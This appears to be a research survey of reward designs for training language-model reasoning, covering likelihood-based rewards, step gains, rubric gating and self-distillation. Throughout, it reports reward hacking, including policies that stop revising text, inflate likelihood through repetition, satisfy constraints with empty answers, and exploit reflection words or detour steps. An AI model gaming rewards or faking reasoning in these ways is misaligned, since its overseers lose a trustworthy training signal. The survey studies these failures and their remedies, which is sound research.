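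Kwiatkowski and colleagues can explain why the traces start to shrink. Before training, the model tended to assign the reference answer a lower log-probability after longer traces for the same proof problem. The correlation between length and log-probability is slightly positive when all the problems are pooled, but group-relative training compares only traces for the same problem. The untrained model also predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after a trace of its own.

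The researchers cannot fully explain why the traces never recover. One hypothesis is that identifying which tokens helped takes more training when a trace is long, so short traces are favored early on. But then a penalty on short traces should help, and the plain probability should cause a similar dip on short-answer problems, which it does not. Another hypothesis is that the model can reason within its layers while writing a long answer, but must write out its reasoning before giving a short one. Data sets with answers of intermediate length could test this, but the researchers leave that to future work.

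They also tried three repairs. The first was a stronger KL penalty. The second was a penalty for every token by which a trace fell short of a threshold $l_0$,

$$R_l(z) = r\,\min(|z|-l_0,\;0),$$

with thresholds from 100 to 500 tokens. They chose $r$ so that the penalty roughly cancelled what the policy had gained by shortening its traces in the first 40 steps. Both repairs kept the traces long but made the reference answers less probable. The third was a warm start, in which the model first practiced predicting reference answers after traces it had already written. Traces then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, which supports the idea that the model was simply not used to having a trace before the answer. Even so, the perplexity stayed close to that of supervised training.

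Tang and colleagues report a better result for JEPO. They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs, and JEPO gave held-out proofs a higher likelihood than supervised training did, both after the same number of passes through the data and at the end of training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that these runs were about ten times as long as their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The models were also larger. Tang and colleagues describe the traces for long answers as high-level outlines, so the reasoning had not disappeared in their runs.

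Yet much of JEPO's progress came from the part of its loss that trains directly on the reference proof. When Tang and colleagues reduced the weight of this part to 0.01, progress was much slower, and without it the likelihood leveled off at a worse value. JEPO also trains the model on each proof with several different traces in front of it, and this variety might reduce overfitting even if the traces contained no useful reasoning. A supervised run with unrelated traces in front of the proofs would test this.

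### Is a vanished trace reward hacking?

In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' runs, the policy did not exploit a flaw in the reward. Held-out reference answers became more probable, and shorter traces helped from the start. The collapse to nearly empty traces doesn't depend on a spurious cue, since such traces have little room for one. The collapse seems to correctly indicate that these traces did not help these models predict the reference text, at least in training runs of this length.

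But predicting a proof under teacher forcing is easier than writing one, because the model is given the earlier lines of the reference, which already reason toward the later ones. The reference thus supplies much of the plan that a trace would have to provide if the model wrote its own proof. Neither research group graded proofs that the models wrote, so their results cannot show whether losing the trace made the proofs worse. A higher likelihood of the reference may no longer have meant better reasoning.

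Results on paragraph revision suggest that the distinction matters. Supervised training on the references lowered the quality of the revisions, and the collapsed models resemble models trained this way. Training with R3, the reward that favors reference tokens whose probability varies between traces, improved the revisions.

In other tasks, omitting the reasoning trace may be the better choice. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that average response length collapsed after about 70 steps of training on subjective labeling tasks, because guessing the label immediately earned at least as much reward as reasoning first. Requiring explicit reasoning lowered performance on most of these tasks. Hidden reasoning while writing a long answer cannot explain this case, because the answers are only labels.

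### Groups in which every response is bad

Long traces can also make the reward less informative, whether or not the policy exploits a cue. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) reports that the reference answer's probability often settles into a narrow range as traces get longer. GRPO then magnifies the small differences that remain. Rewards of 0.901, 0.902, 0.903 and 0.904 produce advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The paper's method selects questions that are less prone to this problem and penalizes needlessly long traces when the rewards have converged. It beats the best earlier method without a verifier by up to 4.0 percent on six of seven benchmarks and uses fewer tokens.

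The same magnification does more harm when no response in the group is acceptable. On ParaRev, a paragraph-revision task, Xu and colleagues found groups in which no response revised anything, yet the responses still received clearly different advantages. In one run with no check on the final answers, the policy ended up making no revisions while its reward stayed high. The policy's entropy fell to near zero after a brief period of exploration, so it had almost stopped sampling alternatives it could have learned from.

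The researchers explain that when the policy finds no effective edits, leaving the text alone maximizes the reward. As an invented example, suppose a reference revision has 258 tokens, the average on ParaRev, and copies all but 8 of them from the original. After a trace that proposes no changes, the model gives each copied token a probability of 0.85 and each new token 0.05. After a trace that proposes edits, some of them in the wrong places, those probabilities are 0.80 and 0.30. The mean is 0.83 for the first trace and 0.78 for the second. Even if each new token counted 2.7 times as much as a copied one, the first trace would still score higher, at 0.79 against 0.76.

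Word-for-word overlap between the original paragraph and the reference is a surface feature directly involved here. R3 reduces its influence but does not remove it. When Xu and colleagues left out both the answer checks and the filter for uninformative questions, performance collapsed late in training under the mean probability and slightly earlier under R3. They attribute the earlier collapse to R3's weights, which can speed up learning but can also magnify differences in groups whose rewards hardly vary.

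### Checks that reject a whole group

Xu and colleagues' remedy is *rubric gating*. For each question, a reference copy of the policy writes a short list of yes-or-no criteria, and the researchers verify that the reference answer meets all of them. A group of responses must then pass two gates before the policy learns from it:

- The *coverage gate* requires at least one response in the group to meet each criterion.
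- The *consistency gate* requires each response in the top 25 percent by R3 to meet at least 60 percent of the criteria.

With 16 responses and five criteria, for example, each of the four highest-scoring responses must meet at least three criteria, and each criterion must be met by at least one of the 16 responses. If a group fails, training skips the update for that group, but the question is used again in later passes through the data. The gates rejected 19.6 percent of groups on ParaRev, 10.4 percent on medical questions and 7.2 percent on legal contracts.

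Gating raised R3's win rate against the untrained model from 57.8 to 61.6 percent on ParaRev and from 54.2 to 56.1 percent on the medical questions. On the contracts, whose answers follow a fixed data format that the criteria capture poorly, the score rose only from 80.6 to 80.8. On held-out ParaRev questions, the model trained with the full method, which includes the question filter, met 81.4 percent of the criteria, compared with 46.2 percent for the untrained model.

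Xu and colleagues also tried adding the rubric score to R3, with equal weights, instead of using it as a gate. The win rate on ParaRev was 54.6 percent, lower than with R3 alone (57.8) or the rubric score alone (55.9), and the policy still stopped revising. They explain that graded scores still let the policy learn from confident responses with no content. Group normalization makes this worse. If every response in a group fails the criteria equally, the rubric score adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out, so R3 alone determines the advantages. A gate avoids this by discarding the group.

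The paper compares the 54.6 percent with 63.7 percent for the full method. Gating without the filter gives 61.6 percent, so the filter may account for about two points of the gap. The source of the rubrics may matter too. The paper describes the judgments as identical in both versions, but it also says the graded scores come from GPT-5 and GPT-4o, while the gates rely on the reference copy of the policy.

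The gates check only final answers, so a flawed reasoning trace still passes if its final answer is acceptable. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some risk of reward hacking remains.

### A related case: rewarding the response's own likelihood

Rewarding the likelihood of the policy's own text, rather than that of a reference answer, allows a more direct form of hacking. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Models trained only on these checks learned to satisfy the constraints while neglecting the request. Asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, one model answered "config". After training, Qwen3-1.7B satisfied the constraints on 41 percent of prompts, up from 22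 percent, but a judge model's rating of its answers fell from 3.98 to 2.16 out of 10.

To restore quality, Yoon and colleagues first added a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell}$ for responses that satisfied at least one constraint. Here $\ell$ is the response's mean log-likelihood per token, which the frozen starting model computes from the request without the constraints. The idea was that a response that ignores the request should look improbable. Instead, the policy learned to write long, repetitive text:

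| | Before training | With the likelihood bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | −1.50 | −0.68 |
| Quality rating | 3.98 | 1.91 |
| Length in tokens | 485 | 1,677 |
| Share of two-token sequences that are unique | 0.713 | 0.177 |

Repetition raises the mean log-probability because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared a few times. If the first 485 tokens of a response kept their average of −1.50, another 1,192 tokens averaging −0.35 (a probability of about 0.70 each) would raise the mean to −0.68. The bonus would rise only from 0.022 to 0.051, while the constraint checks are worth up to 1. But when all the responses in a group score the same on the checks, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and GRPO scales up that small difference.

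Repetition is thus a surface cue that directly affects the reward. Rewards based on a reference answer don't offer quite this shortcut, because the policy can change only the text before the answer, not the answer whose likelihood is scored.

Yoon and colleagues' solution, CALIF, limits how much likelihood can add to the reward. Before training, the starting model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. The log-likelihoods of these two answers given the request alone normally serve as a lower and an upper bound. A response between the bounds that satisfies at least one constraint gets a fixed bonus of 0.1. A response below the lower bound gets only the constraint reward. A response above the upper bound gets no reward, even if it satisfies every constraint.

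With both bounds, responses were 550 tokens long and had the highest quality rating, 4.01. Without the upper bound, they grew to 780 tokens and the rating was 3.51. Without the lower bound, they shrank to 106 tokens and the rating was 2.16, the same as with no bonus. However, across five model configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction only from 27.0 to 34.6 percent, while training on the checks alone raised it to 44.9 percent.

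## Does rewarding each step for its likelihood gain help, or open new loopholes?

A single reward at the end of a long trace gives little information about which step helped. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so when an attempt fails, a good first step becomes less likely along with the mistake that caused the failure. Groups in which every attempt fails provide no training signal. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search engine, and such groups made up about 58 percent of the first batch.

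Step rewards address both problems, but they usually need labeled steps to train a process reward model, or many sampled completions from each step to see how often they succeed. The likelihood gain needs only the reference answer. For step $t$, it is

$$g_t = \log p(a^* \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_t) - \log p(a^* \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

Calculating the likelihood gain of each step takes little compute. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, append one copy of the reference answer per step to the end of the trace and mask each copy to keep it from attending to the text after its own step. A single pass of the scorer then gives all the probabilities.

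### What the gains add up to

The step gains add up to the gain of the whole trace, because every log-probability except the first and the last cancels.

Suppose the probability of the reference answer starts at 0.2 and moves to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. The gains in log-likelihood are 1.10, −0.69 and 1.10. The unrounded gains sum to 1.50, the same as for a trace that goes straight from 0.2 to 0.9, so the detour adds no reward.

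*Potential-based reward shaping*, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, relies on the same cancellation. The designer assigns each state a potential $\Phi$ and rewards each move with $\gamma\Phi(\text{new}) - \Phi(\text{old})$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. These extra rewards do not change which policy is best, as long as every trace ends with the same potential, usually zero. With $\Phi = \log p(a^*)$, the end potential differs between traces. Resetting it to zero would add a last reward of $-\log 0.9 = 0.11$ in the example, and every trace would then total $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$. Without the reset, the step gains add the ordinary log-probability reward to the objective, including its incentive to hedge.

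*TIPS* explicitly uses this technique to reward search agents, with the answer's likelihood under a teacher model as the potential, and describes the rewards as policy-invariant. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reports a relative improvement of 11.8 percent in exact-match score over PPO, an older training algorithm.

If a step's credit is its own gain plus all later gains, it equals the final log-probability of the reference answer minus the log-probability just before the step. The subtracted term depends only on text written before the step, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the average gradient unchanged. Step gains used this way therefore train the policy in the same average direction as a log-probability reward on the whole trace. They can reduce noise in the gradient but add no new incentives, good or bad.

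### How common adjustments break the sum

Training methods rarely use these gains unmodified. One common change is to clip negative gains to zero. This raises the detour's total reward from 1.50 to 2.20, and each further time the likelihood falls to 0.3 and returns to 0.6 would add another 0.69. A policy could therefore increase its reward by adding steps that make the reference answer less likely, then steps that reverse the drop.

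*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rewarding a step only for how far it raises the likelihood above the previous best. The detour gets 1.10 for the first step, nothing for the second and 0.41 for the third, again totaling 1.50. A fall after the peak is still not penalized, so a trace that reaches 0.9 and ends at 0.3 also gets 1.50. The paper limits this problem by counting step rewards only when the final answer is correct.

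They mainly use the gains to shorten traces, by putting most of the length penalty on steps with small gains. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the average length by 64.3 percent and raised accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 47.7 to 53.4 percent. Only 4 percent of steps had a gain above 0.5. The other steps may still be useful, since checking a result or setting up an equation may have no immediate effect on the answer's probability.

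Normalization breaks the sum less visibly. Suppose a group contains the three-step detour and a trace that goes from 0.2 to 0.9 in one step. Their four gains have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.85. After normalization, the single step scores +0.88 and the detour's three steps add up to −0.88, although both traces had the same total before. The number of steps affects the total because subtracting the mean gives each step with no gain a negative reward if the mean is positive, and a positive reward if it is negative.

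Discounting favors early rises, even if they do not last. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a gain of 1 followed by a loss of 1 leaves a net reward of 0.1. Proper shaping prevents this by multiplying the new potential by $\gamma$, but the plain difference in log-probabilities lacks that factor.

Even when the steps' gains add up to the correct total, the credit can be divided badly among them. Suppose five steps of a calculation produce intermediate results and the sixth combines them and writes "102". If the scorer cannot finish the calculation by itself, the first five steps gain almost nothing and the sixth gets nearly all the credit. Adding later gains to each step's credit rewards the first five steps too, but the more heavily the method discounts later gains, the less credit those steps receive.

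### Search agents

Most work on step gains concerns search agents, models that work in *turns* of reasoning, querying a search engine and reading the results. A retrieved page can bring the reference answer into the context without the agent inferring anything. *TSPO* (2026) gives credit for the first turn whose results contain the answer string. An analysis of 51,713 searches supports the assumption that finding the string predicts a correct final answer. Finding a page with the answer is much of a search agent's job, so rewarding the string's appearance is less suspect here than in a mathematical derivation. But a page can contain the right name without connecting it to the question.

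Wang and colleagues' method, IGPO, measures the likelihood gain from a whole turn, including the retrieved text. Before scoring, it puts the reference answer after a fixed statement that there is now enough information to answer. It normalizes the gains separately from the reward for the final answer, then gives each turn the discounted sum of the rewards from that turn onward. Wang and colleagues report that IGPO consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially with smaller models.

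Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A2TGPO*, found much smaller benefits when they reran IGPO. It beat GRPO by 0.15 to 0.31 points in five of six comparisons and lost by 1.14 points in the sixth, which used multi-hop questions (those that require combining several facts). However, they describe IGPO as normalizing the gains together with the final reward, while Wang and colleagues keep the two separate. If the rerun followed the *A2TGPO* description, its results may understate IGPO's benefits.

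Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to pooling gains from different turns. The first search tends to have a large gain because the agent starts with nothing, and an informative first result leaves less for later searches to add. Their method, A²TGPO, therefore compares each turn only with the same turn in other attempts. It divides each sum of later gains by the square root of the number of turns in it, so that long searches do not get larger advantages. It also allows larger policy updates on turns with high gains. The table gives Qwen3-4B's exact-match percentage as Chen and colleagues added these parts one by one.

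| Method | Multi-hop questions | Single-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final reward only | 46.02 | 54.97 |
| IGPO | 44.88 | 55.12 |
| + comparison within the same turn | 46.27 | 55.58 |
| + division by the square root | 46.71 | 55.77 |
| + update size linked to the gain (A²TGPO) | 48.06 | 56.44 |

On multi-hop questions, rewarding each step for its likelihood gain accounts for only 0.69 points of the 2.04-point lead over GRPO. The rest comes with the last change, which uses the gain to set how far the policy may move.

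Comparing turns by position can also penalize a fast search. Suppose one agent finds the answer at turn 1 and gains nothing at turn 2, while another gains nothing at turn 1 and finds the answer at turn 2. Normalized within each turn, the first agent's gains are +1 and −1, and the second agent's are −1 and +1. Adding later gains to each turn gives both agents zero credit for turn 1, but at turn 2 the first gets −1 and the second +1. The fast agent does better only if it stops searching once it has the answer. That incentive may be useful, and the longest responses did shrink from about 6,000 to 4,000 tokens during training. But a second search that verifies the first would also be penalized.

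### A frozen scorer

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) studies a more controlled setting, where an agent chooses which passages to read from a fixed collection. The scorer is the frozen starting model, so the reward for a given passage does not drift as the policy changes. It computes the answer's likelihood from only the question and the passages read so far. The agent can therefore raise the gain by choosing different passages but not by rewording its reasoning, which removes many of the spurious cues available in ordinary traces. It can still choose a passage merely because it contains the answer.

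With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO reached an F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) of 0.430 after 50 steps and then collapsed. By step 150, every response broke the required format and got the same penalty, so learning stopped. CIGPO kept improving and reached 0.518 at step 200.

This is weak evidence that the gains carry useful information. Dou attributes the rescue to keeping rewards varied and suggests that a simpler signal might work as well. The study has no control run with random step rewards and does not test the method's components separately. It uses one data set, one run per method and groups of only two responses, in which identical rewards are especially likely. In preliminary runs that clipped the gains to ±0.5 and normalized them together with the final reward, the variation almost vanished and only 2 percent of outputs were correct.

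The summed gains differ by outcome, averaging 4.06 in attempts with correct answers, 2.10 in well-formed attempts with wrong answers, and 2.97 in attempts that broke the format. A failed attempt can therefore still receive a sizable reward. Dou notes that easier questions could explain part of the difference. Between steps 100 and 200, exact matches fell from 24.2 to 15.0 percent while F1 rose. Dou interprets this as better recall of parts of the answer at the expense of precision.

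In *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the gain mainly to decide which unfinished searches to continue. Promising searches get more of a fixed budget, but the reward for a completed search depends on whether its answer is correct. A misleading page can therefore waste computation, but it earns no reward by itself unless the search stops without an answer, in which case the reward is based on the gains. The researchers report that the method improved average accuracy over the strongest alternative by 2.9 percent with a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.8 percent with a 7-billion-parameter one.

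### Subtracting the score under random pages

Liang and colleagues object that IGPO's gain mixes the effects of reasoning, query and retrieved text. IG-Search isolates the retrieved text by comparing it with random text:

$$\text{IG}_t = \log p(a^* \mid C_t) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \log p(a^* \mid C_t^{(j)}).$$

Here $C_t$ is the context up to and including search $t$, with the retrieved pages and the agent's summary of them. Each $C_t^{(j)}$ is the same context, but with pages and a summary from a search for a different question. Both terms include the agent's reasoning, its query and the earlier searches, so if the agent guesses the answer in its reasoning, both log-probabilities rise and much of the effect cancels. The random pages also have about the same length and layout as the real ones, so the effects of those cues largely cancel too.

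Comparing retrieved pages with random ones does not cancel the effect of the retrieved pages' content. In one example from Liang and colleagues, the question asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The first query looks only for the psychologist, Wilhelm Wundt, but the page it returns also names his father, Maximilian Wundt. That query gets a gain of 1.52, while the second query, which asks for the father, gets 0.74. Here the first page supports the answer, but a page that mentioned Maximilian Wundt in an unrelated list would contain the same string and could also raise the answer's likelihood more than random pages do. Random pages with the answer string inserted would be a stricter baseline, but Liang and colleagues did not test one. *InfoPO* avoids the problem by leaving the reference answer out of the reward and rewarding turns whose feedback changes what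 the agent does next.

A relevant page can also score lower than random ones. When asked what year the Eiffel Tower was completed, the model could already answer 1889 without searching. The retrieved page also mentioned 1887, which lowered the model's probability for 1889, so the correct query received a gain of −0.24. IG-Search therefore ignores all gains between −0.5 and 0.5.

The method applies the remaining gains only to the tokens of the query and divides them by the query's length. Without this division, the policy learned to write needlessly long queries, since each token received a bonus. The method also multiplies negative gains by 0.1. When they were left at full strength, the agent learned to avoid searching, and the average number of searches fell toward 1.0 instead of settling at about 1.85. The table gives the average percentage of exact matches on seven question sets for a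 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.0 |
| No step gains | 40.3 |
| Negative gains at full strength | 39.1 |
| Small gains included | 41.6 |
| Large gains not compressed | 42.0 |
| No division by query length | 40.8 |
| Gains applied to reasoning and query | 42.2 |
| Gains applied to all tokens | 41.3 |
| Baseline: random pages, but the agent's own summary | 42.8 |
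| Baseline: lowest-ranked results for the same query | 41.4 |
| Baseline: no pages | 40.3 |

Rewarding step gains did more harm than good with full-strength penalties and did not help with an empty baseline. The differences of a point or less may be partly due to chance, but the main improvement held up over three runs. Models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, improved by 2.1 to 3.5 points.

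Subtracting the score of the lowest-ranked pages made training worse, a result that is harder to interpret. These pages share vocabulary with the topic, so subtracting their score should remove more of the credit for merely being on topic. Liang and colleagues explain that the overlap reduces the contrast between good and bad searches. Their measure of search quality counts the searches whose results contain the reference answer, which is the cue in question, so it does not establish whether the agent finds better evidence. The higher exact-match scores are a stronger sign that it does, since the agent still has to pick the right answer from the page.

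### Rewarding reflection words

Stories and essays have no single correct answer, but a reasoning step can still raise the likelihood of a reference text. In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) reward such a step only if it also contains a word or phrase from a list of self-reflection markers, such as "wait", "but" or "let me think". They argue that without this condition, the rise in likelihood could come from ordinary text rather than the model reconsidering its work.

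The condition makes the reward depend partly on word choice. A model can write "but" without reconsidering anything, and if the step would have raised the likelihood anyway, adding the word is enough to get it rewarded.

The researchers include two safeguards. They count the rises without regard to their size, so one large jump in likelihood cannot dominate the reward. They also limit the reward for long traces. With $n$ rewarded steps, the total is

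$$R = 0.7\tanh(n/2) + 0.3\,R_{\text{rank}},$$

where $R_{\text{rank}}$ is the share of the other responses in the group that make the reference text less likely than this one does. The first rewarded step adds 0.32 to the total, the second 0.21, the third 0.10 and the fourth 0.04, so the incentive to add more soon fades.

But three steps that each raise the likelihood earn 0.63 from the first term if they contain a listed word and nothing if they don't. Moving from last to first place in the ranking adds only 0.3. Counting rises also brings back the detour problem. If every step contains a listed word, a path that goes from 0.2 up to 0.6, down to 0.3 and up to 0.9 has two rises, while the direct path from 0.2 to 0.9 has one. A rise of a thousandth counts as much as a large one, so random fluctuations can earn rewards too. The safeguards limit how much the policy can gain from the cue, but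 they do not eliminate the gain.

The ablations partly confirm the concern. All versions start from a Qwen3-8B model already trained on traces with reflection words. HelloBench-C tests text completion, HelloBench-G tests writing under set constraints, and the other two benchmarks cover creative and general writing.

| Training | HelloBench-C | HelloBench-G | Creative Writing | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
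| Starting model | 38.70 | 41.96 | 71.92 | 76.63 |
| Reflection reward only | 33.69 | 46.60 | 68.56 | 77.01 |
| Ranking only | 38.92 | 41.63 | 71.29 | 77.15 |
| Both (OPERA) | 38.91 | 49.79 | 72.89 | 78.19 |

Used alone, the reflection reward made the model worse than the starting model on two of the four benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues warn that it may lead the model to optimize "the appearance of reasoning" and conclude that it needs to be balanced by the ranking. The combination scored highest on three benchmarks and nearly tied on the fourth. Its largest advantage over the ranking alone, 8.16 points on HelloBench-G, is smaller than the standard deviation of about 10 reported for both scores. Training also lasted only 26 steps, which gave the policy little time to learn that using the listed words increases the reward.

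## What goes wrong when the model that writes or scores the reasoning has seen the answer?

A policy that has not seen the reference answer gains little by stating a guess, because the guess is rewarded only when it is right. Some training methods remove this protection by showing the answer to the model that writes the reasoning traces, or to a model that scores traces from a policy that has not seen it. In a related setup, a helper model rewrites the question for another model and can include an answer in the new wording.

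A model that has seen the answer when it writes the reasoning can state the answer every time and earn almost as much reward as it would for a derivation. If only the scorer has seen the answer, the policy still has to guess it, but its tokens earn credit for resembling what someone who knows the answer would write, and the policy can learn to write that way without having the answer. A helper that writes a new question without having seen the answer must also guess, but a correct guess makes the solving model succeed even if the new question is no clearer.

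### Traces written with the answer in view

Trainers often sample reasoning traces from a model, keep those that reach the right answer and fine-tune on them. When no sample succeeds, they commonly put the answer in the prompt and ask the model for a trace that reaches it, a method introduced with the self-taught reasoner (STaR) in 2022. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how this affects the training data.

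Qwen3-8B wrote traces for the same mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, while the other added the reference answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept a pair of traces, one from each prompt, for each of the 935 problems where both traces reached the correct final answer. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the traces written without the answer and another on the traces written with it, using identical settings.

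They defined the *answer-first rate* as the share of traces that state the reference answer within the first 20 percent of the reasoning. It was 26.6 percent for blind traces and 47.4 percent for answer-conditioned ones, a rise of 20.8 points. The blind rate is well above zero partly because some problems have answers, such as 2, that can turn up early by accident. The traces are paired by problem, so the choice of problems cannot explain the rise.

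The table gives the accuracy of the two trained students.

| Test | Blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Before this training, the model scored 95.2 percent on MATH-500. The blind traces did not improve on that, so almost all of the loss is a drop from the model's already high starting score. A weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, rose from 79.6 to 89.7 percent with blind traces but only to 82.4 percent with answer-conditioned ones. Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests, which require little derivation.

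The answer-conditioned traces were shorter, but length does not explain the damage. When the researchers cut the blind traces to the same lengths, a student trained on them still scored 95.0 percent. At test time, the student trained on answer-conditioned traces wrote longer responses than the student trained on blind traces. It failed to reach any answer on 7.4 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4 percent for the other student, and it was still 9.5 points less accurate on problems where both finished. Training only on short traces written with the answer in view may not teach a model how to search for an answer it hasn't seen.

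Much of the harm comes from stating the answer early. A student trained only on the 438 answer-first traces scored 64.2 percent, while one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2. Students trained on blind traces for the same two sets of problems scored 94.0 and 94.8, so differences between the problems explain little of the gap. When the researchers deleted the one line in each answer-first trace that first stated the answer, typically 1.4 percent of the text, accuracy rose to 88.8 percent. That is still about five points below the score with blind traces, which suggests that the rest of the trace also does some harm.

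Most of this damage comes from asking the model to reason toward the answer, rather than from showing it the answer. The researchers kept the answer in the prompt and varied only the instruction. Asking the model to derive the result before stating it cut the loss on MATH-500 from 16.2 to 4.3 points, and two more neutral instructions cut it to 1.3 and 0.7. This is somewhat reassuring for methods such as RAVR, which tells the model that has seen the answer to write as if it were discovering the solution.

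The answer-first rate may also help predict the loss before training. Across eight models, the rise in the rate correlated with the later loss at 0.96. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the rate did not rise and the loss was only 1.2 points. Using informed traces only for problems the model had failed, as STaR does, still led to a loss of 4.0 points.

A correctness filter cannot catch these traces, because they all end in the right answer. A likelihood reward would probably not catch them either, because the answer is almost certain once the trace has stated it. Lee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their experiments do not show whether adding such a reward would make the damage worse.

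### Scoring each token with an informed teacher

*On-policy self-distillation* leaves the writing to the blind policy, which the literature calls the student. The teacher is normally a frozen copy of the same model, and its prompt also contains the reference answer or a worked solution. The student writes a trace, and the teacher reads it and gives its own probability for every token without writing anything. For the token $z_t$, the signal is

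$$d_t = \log p(z_t \mid x, a^*, z_{<t}) - \log p(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}),$$

where $z_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens. A positive value means that knowing the answer makes the token more likely. The usual loss averages this log difference over every token the teacher might write at that position, and training changes the student to reduce the result.

On-policy self-distillation is attractive because it provides a signal at every token with very little computation. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-4B for 50 steps in 1.1 GPU-hours, compared with 172 for GRPO. But mathematics accuracy fell from 62.3 to 60.1 percent with self-distillation and rose to 62.8 percent with GRPO. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, self-distillation did slightly better than GRPO.

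If the model's probabilities are coherent, the Bayes identity implies that the differences $d_t$ of a trace add up to its likelihood gain, so their sum would be as good a signal as the log-likelihood reward. But self-distillation uses each difference separately, and a single token's difference can be large for reasons unrelated to correctness. The table shows invented probabilities for a student working out 17 × 6.

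| Token in the student's trace | Student | Informed teacher | $d_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait", before checking a step | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 |
| "so", before a conclusion | 0.10 | 0.30 | +1.10 |
| End of the trace, right after a result | 0.05 | 0.25 | +1.61 |
| "42", as the product of 7 and 6 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| "52", as the product of 7 and 6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.51 |

The correct product gets almost no credit because it was already easy for the student. The largest differences are in style, confidence and brevity. A writer that knows the result has no reason to hesitate and can stop sooner, but a student that doesn't know it may need to check its work.

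In their review of self-distillation research, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) describe this pattern as a main cause of failure. A teacher that has seen the solution favors connectives and content that follows directly from the solution, and penalizes words of deliberation such as "wait" and "maybe". They cite a relative loss of up to 17 percent for models that reason at length before answering.

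The teacher's penalty on reconsideration words may not be what causes the drop in accuracy. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher lowered the probability of these words both where training helped and where it hurt. When they switched off the training loss at those words, the student used them about as often as before and was no more accurate.

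They also averaged $d_t$ over each response and compared correct with incorrect responses to the same question. With a full reasoning trace in the teacher's prompt, correct responses had the higher average when the student answered directly, but incorrect responses had the higher average when it reasoned at length first. The same teacher can therefore favor correct or incorrect responses, depending on whether the student reasons at length before answering.

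### What does the teacher learn from the answer?

If the probabilities were coherent, the student's prediction for the next token would be the average of the teacher's predictions over all the answers the student considers possible. The teacher could then add only the knowledge of which answer is true, so an unrelated or false reference should be useless or harmful, which experiments can test.

Li and colleagues gave the teacher the question along with either its full solution, only its correct final answer, or a different problem and its solution. They trained five Qwen and OLMo models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on traces of up to 256 or 1,024 tokens and tested them on competition mathematics.

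Each entry in the table gives average accuracy over eight attempts, then the share of questions solved at least once in eight.

| Teacher's context | Up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.6 / 70.5 | 49.6 / 70.5 |
| Full solution | 50.5 / 71.5 | 48.6 / 69.3 |
| Unrelated problem and solution | 48.9 / 69.7 | 48.5 / 67.7 |
| Correct answer only | 45.9 / 65.7 | 44.6 / 65.7 |

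The unrelated solution gave better results than the correct answer on both measures at both lengths, with average accuracy 3.0 and 3.9 points higher. At 1,024 tokens, its average accuracy almost matched that of the genuine solution. But it did not improve on the untrained models and only did less damage than the correct answer. The ranking also varies between models. For Qwen3-1.7B at 1,024 tokens, the unrelated solution gave higher average accuracy than the correct answer (36.8 versus 35.1 percent), but a smaller share of questions were solved at least once (55.8 versus 58.3 percent).

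Showing the teacher a wrong answer worked about as well as showing it the correct one. On questions with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0 percent to 39.9 when the teacher saw the correct answer, and to 42.2 or 40.8 when it saw a wrong one, depending on how the researchers had altered the number. The correctness of the answer therefore does not explain Qwen's improvement. OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse in every version.

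This is partly because any text in the prompt changes how the teacher writes. Across ten models, an unrelated solution moved the teacher's predictions more than three times as far from the student's, in KL divergence, as the correct answer did. The bare answer moved them least but did the most damage in the comparison above, so the size of the shift does not predict how useful it is. Li and colleagues changed the whole prompt at once, so their test cannot separate the effects of length, layout and content.

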